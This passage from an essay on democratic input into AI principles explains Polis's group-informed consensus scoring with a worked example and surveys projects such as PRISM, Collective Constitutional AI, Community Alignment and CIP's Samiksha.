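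For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

It multiplies these estimates across the groups to get a score that Small and colleagues call "group-aware consensus". *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) uses the now common name "group-informed consensus". The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%.

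Suppose 1,000 parents discuss attention scores, and Polis sorts them into groups of 900 and 100. Everyone votes on two statements. Statement A is "Schools may score attention if most parents agree." Statement B is "Schools may never show a child's score to other families."

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in the group of 900 | 810 | 585 |
| Agreements in the group of 100 | 20 | 62 |
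| Agreement overall | 83.0% | 64.7% |
| Estimate for the group of 900 | 811 / 902 = 0.899 | 586 / 902 = 0.650 |
| Estimate for the group of 100 | 21 / 102 = 0.206 | 63 / 102 = 0.618 |
| Score | 0.185 | 0.401 |

Statement A wins on a majority count, but statement B wins on the consensus score. Statement B is less popular, but most people in both groups can accept it. The parents may have different reasons for accepting it, so the result could be the beginning of an overlapping consensus or just a coincidence of interests.

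A high score doesn't guarantee majority support in every group. If 855 of the larger group and 45 of the smaller one agreed with another statement, it would score 0.43 and beat B, although most of the smaller group hadn't agreed with it. A statement can also score well when one group hasn't voted on it. If 810 of the larger group agreed with a statement that nobody in the smaller group had seen, the formula would estimate the smaller group's agreement at one half and give the statement a score of 0.45. A drafting body should also set a minimum level of agreement and a minimum number of votes for each group.

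The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it put all 1,000 parents in one group, A would win by 0.83 to 0.65. Adding a third group that supported B at 65% would lower B's score to about 0.26, so scores from discussions with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

Polis groups people by how they vote, not by nationality or religion. This avoids assuming that all Japanese or all Muslims think alike, but a small minority can be counted as part of a larger group if its members vote with that group on most statements. An international committee could also calculate the score by country or language community, though someone would have to decide which communities to include. The committee could then look closely at any statement that scores well by one grouping and badly by the other.

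Small and colleagues' main example comes from Taiwan, where the government had to decide in 2015 how to regulate the taxi app Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. The participants split into one group for Uber and one against it, but both wanted safe rides, fair regulation and liability insurance. The wording of the statements mattered a great deal. For example, Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. In 2016 the government created rules for taxis that passengers book through an app. This is one of the few cases in which such a process helped to change the law.

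Moderators removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the analysis excluded more than a third of the participants because they had cast too few votes. Small and colleagues admit that Polis relies on benevolent moderators. A government that wanted to hide dissent could delete statements that expressed it and then report a strong consensus. The Taiwanese participants also shared a language and a government that had promised to listen. Polis analyses only votes, so it could handle several languages, but voters would need good translations.

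Agreement on separate statements doesn't produce a policy either. The parents may support both "Schools should use every tool that helps children learn" and "Schools should not record children's faces," but someone still has to decide what happens when the best tool records faces.

### Testing principles on models and cases

Drafters can use test cases for the behaviour of AI systems as well as for bans. Suppose delegates agree that "AI should respect family relationships". A test case could be a 17-year-old who tells a chatbot that she is secretly seeing someone her parents would reject. The chatbot could keep her secret, encourage her to talk to her parents, or refuse to discuss the relationship. Before adopting the principle, the drafters could ask people in each country to rate these responses. If Indonesians and Swedes prefer different ones, the delegates have agreed only on the principle's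 wording.

In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, an early large collection of such ratings. It recorded how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the replies of 21 AI models in about 8,000 conversations, and linked the ratings to information about each person. The models' ranking depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. But the participants were online workers who wrote in English, so the dataset provides little evidence about people who speak only Yoruba, for example. Van Liemt and colleagues also criticise such projects for relying on predefined aspects of culture. This criticism applies only partly to PRISM, because participants wrote their own messages to the models.

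Collective Constitutional AI tried to write the principles with the public. In 2023, Anthropic and CIP asked about 1,000 American adults to use Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers used the group-informed score to choose which rules to include. About half of the ideas in the resulting "constitution" overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The statements that were too divisive to include included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so a dispute that commentators usually place between East and West also appeared within a sample from one country.

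Anthropic trained a research model on the public's principles. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the version it used for its Claude 3 models. Public input therefore changed models used around the world, although all of that input came from Americans.

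The Community Alignment dataset, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere released in 2025, covers more languages. They first compared the preferences of 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States with the replies of 21 models, and found that the people varied much more than the models did. Ratings can therefore miss some preferences. If a model offers the eldest child four replies that all recommend following their own dreams, no rating can show that someone would rather hear about caring for their parents. The researchers therefore had a model write deliberately different replies, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons between them.

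The dataset includes no country in Africa or East Asia, so it can't test most claims about ubuntu or Confucian harmony. Anyone can use it, but whoever trains a model on it still has to decide what to do when Indians and Italians prefer different replies. OpenAI made such decisions itself in August 2025, after comparing the views of more than 1,000 people in several countries with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI decided which changes to accept and revised some passages.

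More recent projects involve the public in writing the tests. *Democracy and AI* describes Samiksha, which CIP launched in India in 2025 with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across India for digital work. Karya's workers helped produce more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages, about health, farming, education and law, and people made over 100,000 evaluations of the answers. In another CIP project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for political bias. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, CIP and local groups tested models on practical questions about voting, and most of the models gave generic answers of little use. CIP says that tests like these have influenced how companies tune and release models, but doesn't say which models.

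Some researchers now ask whether AI could stand in for the public. A "digital twin" is a model meant to answer as a particular group of people would, and a drafting body could question thousands of them in an afternoon. CIP checks such models against the answers real people gave in the Global Dialogues. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, writes that this can show which communities a model systematically misrepresents. This check works only for communities that took part. If no older women from rural Cameroon answered the original questions, nobody can tell whether their digital twins are accurate, and the drafting body would have to ask the women themselves.
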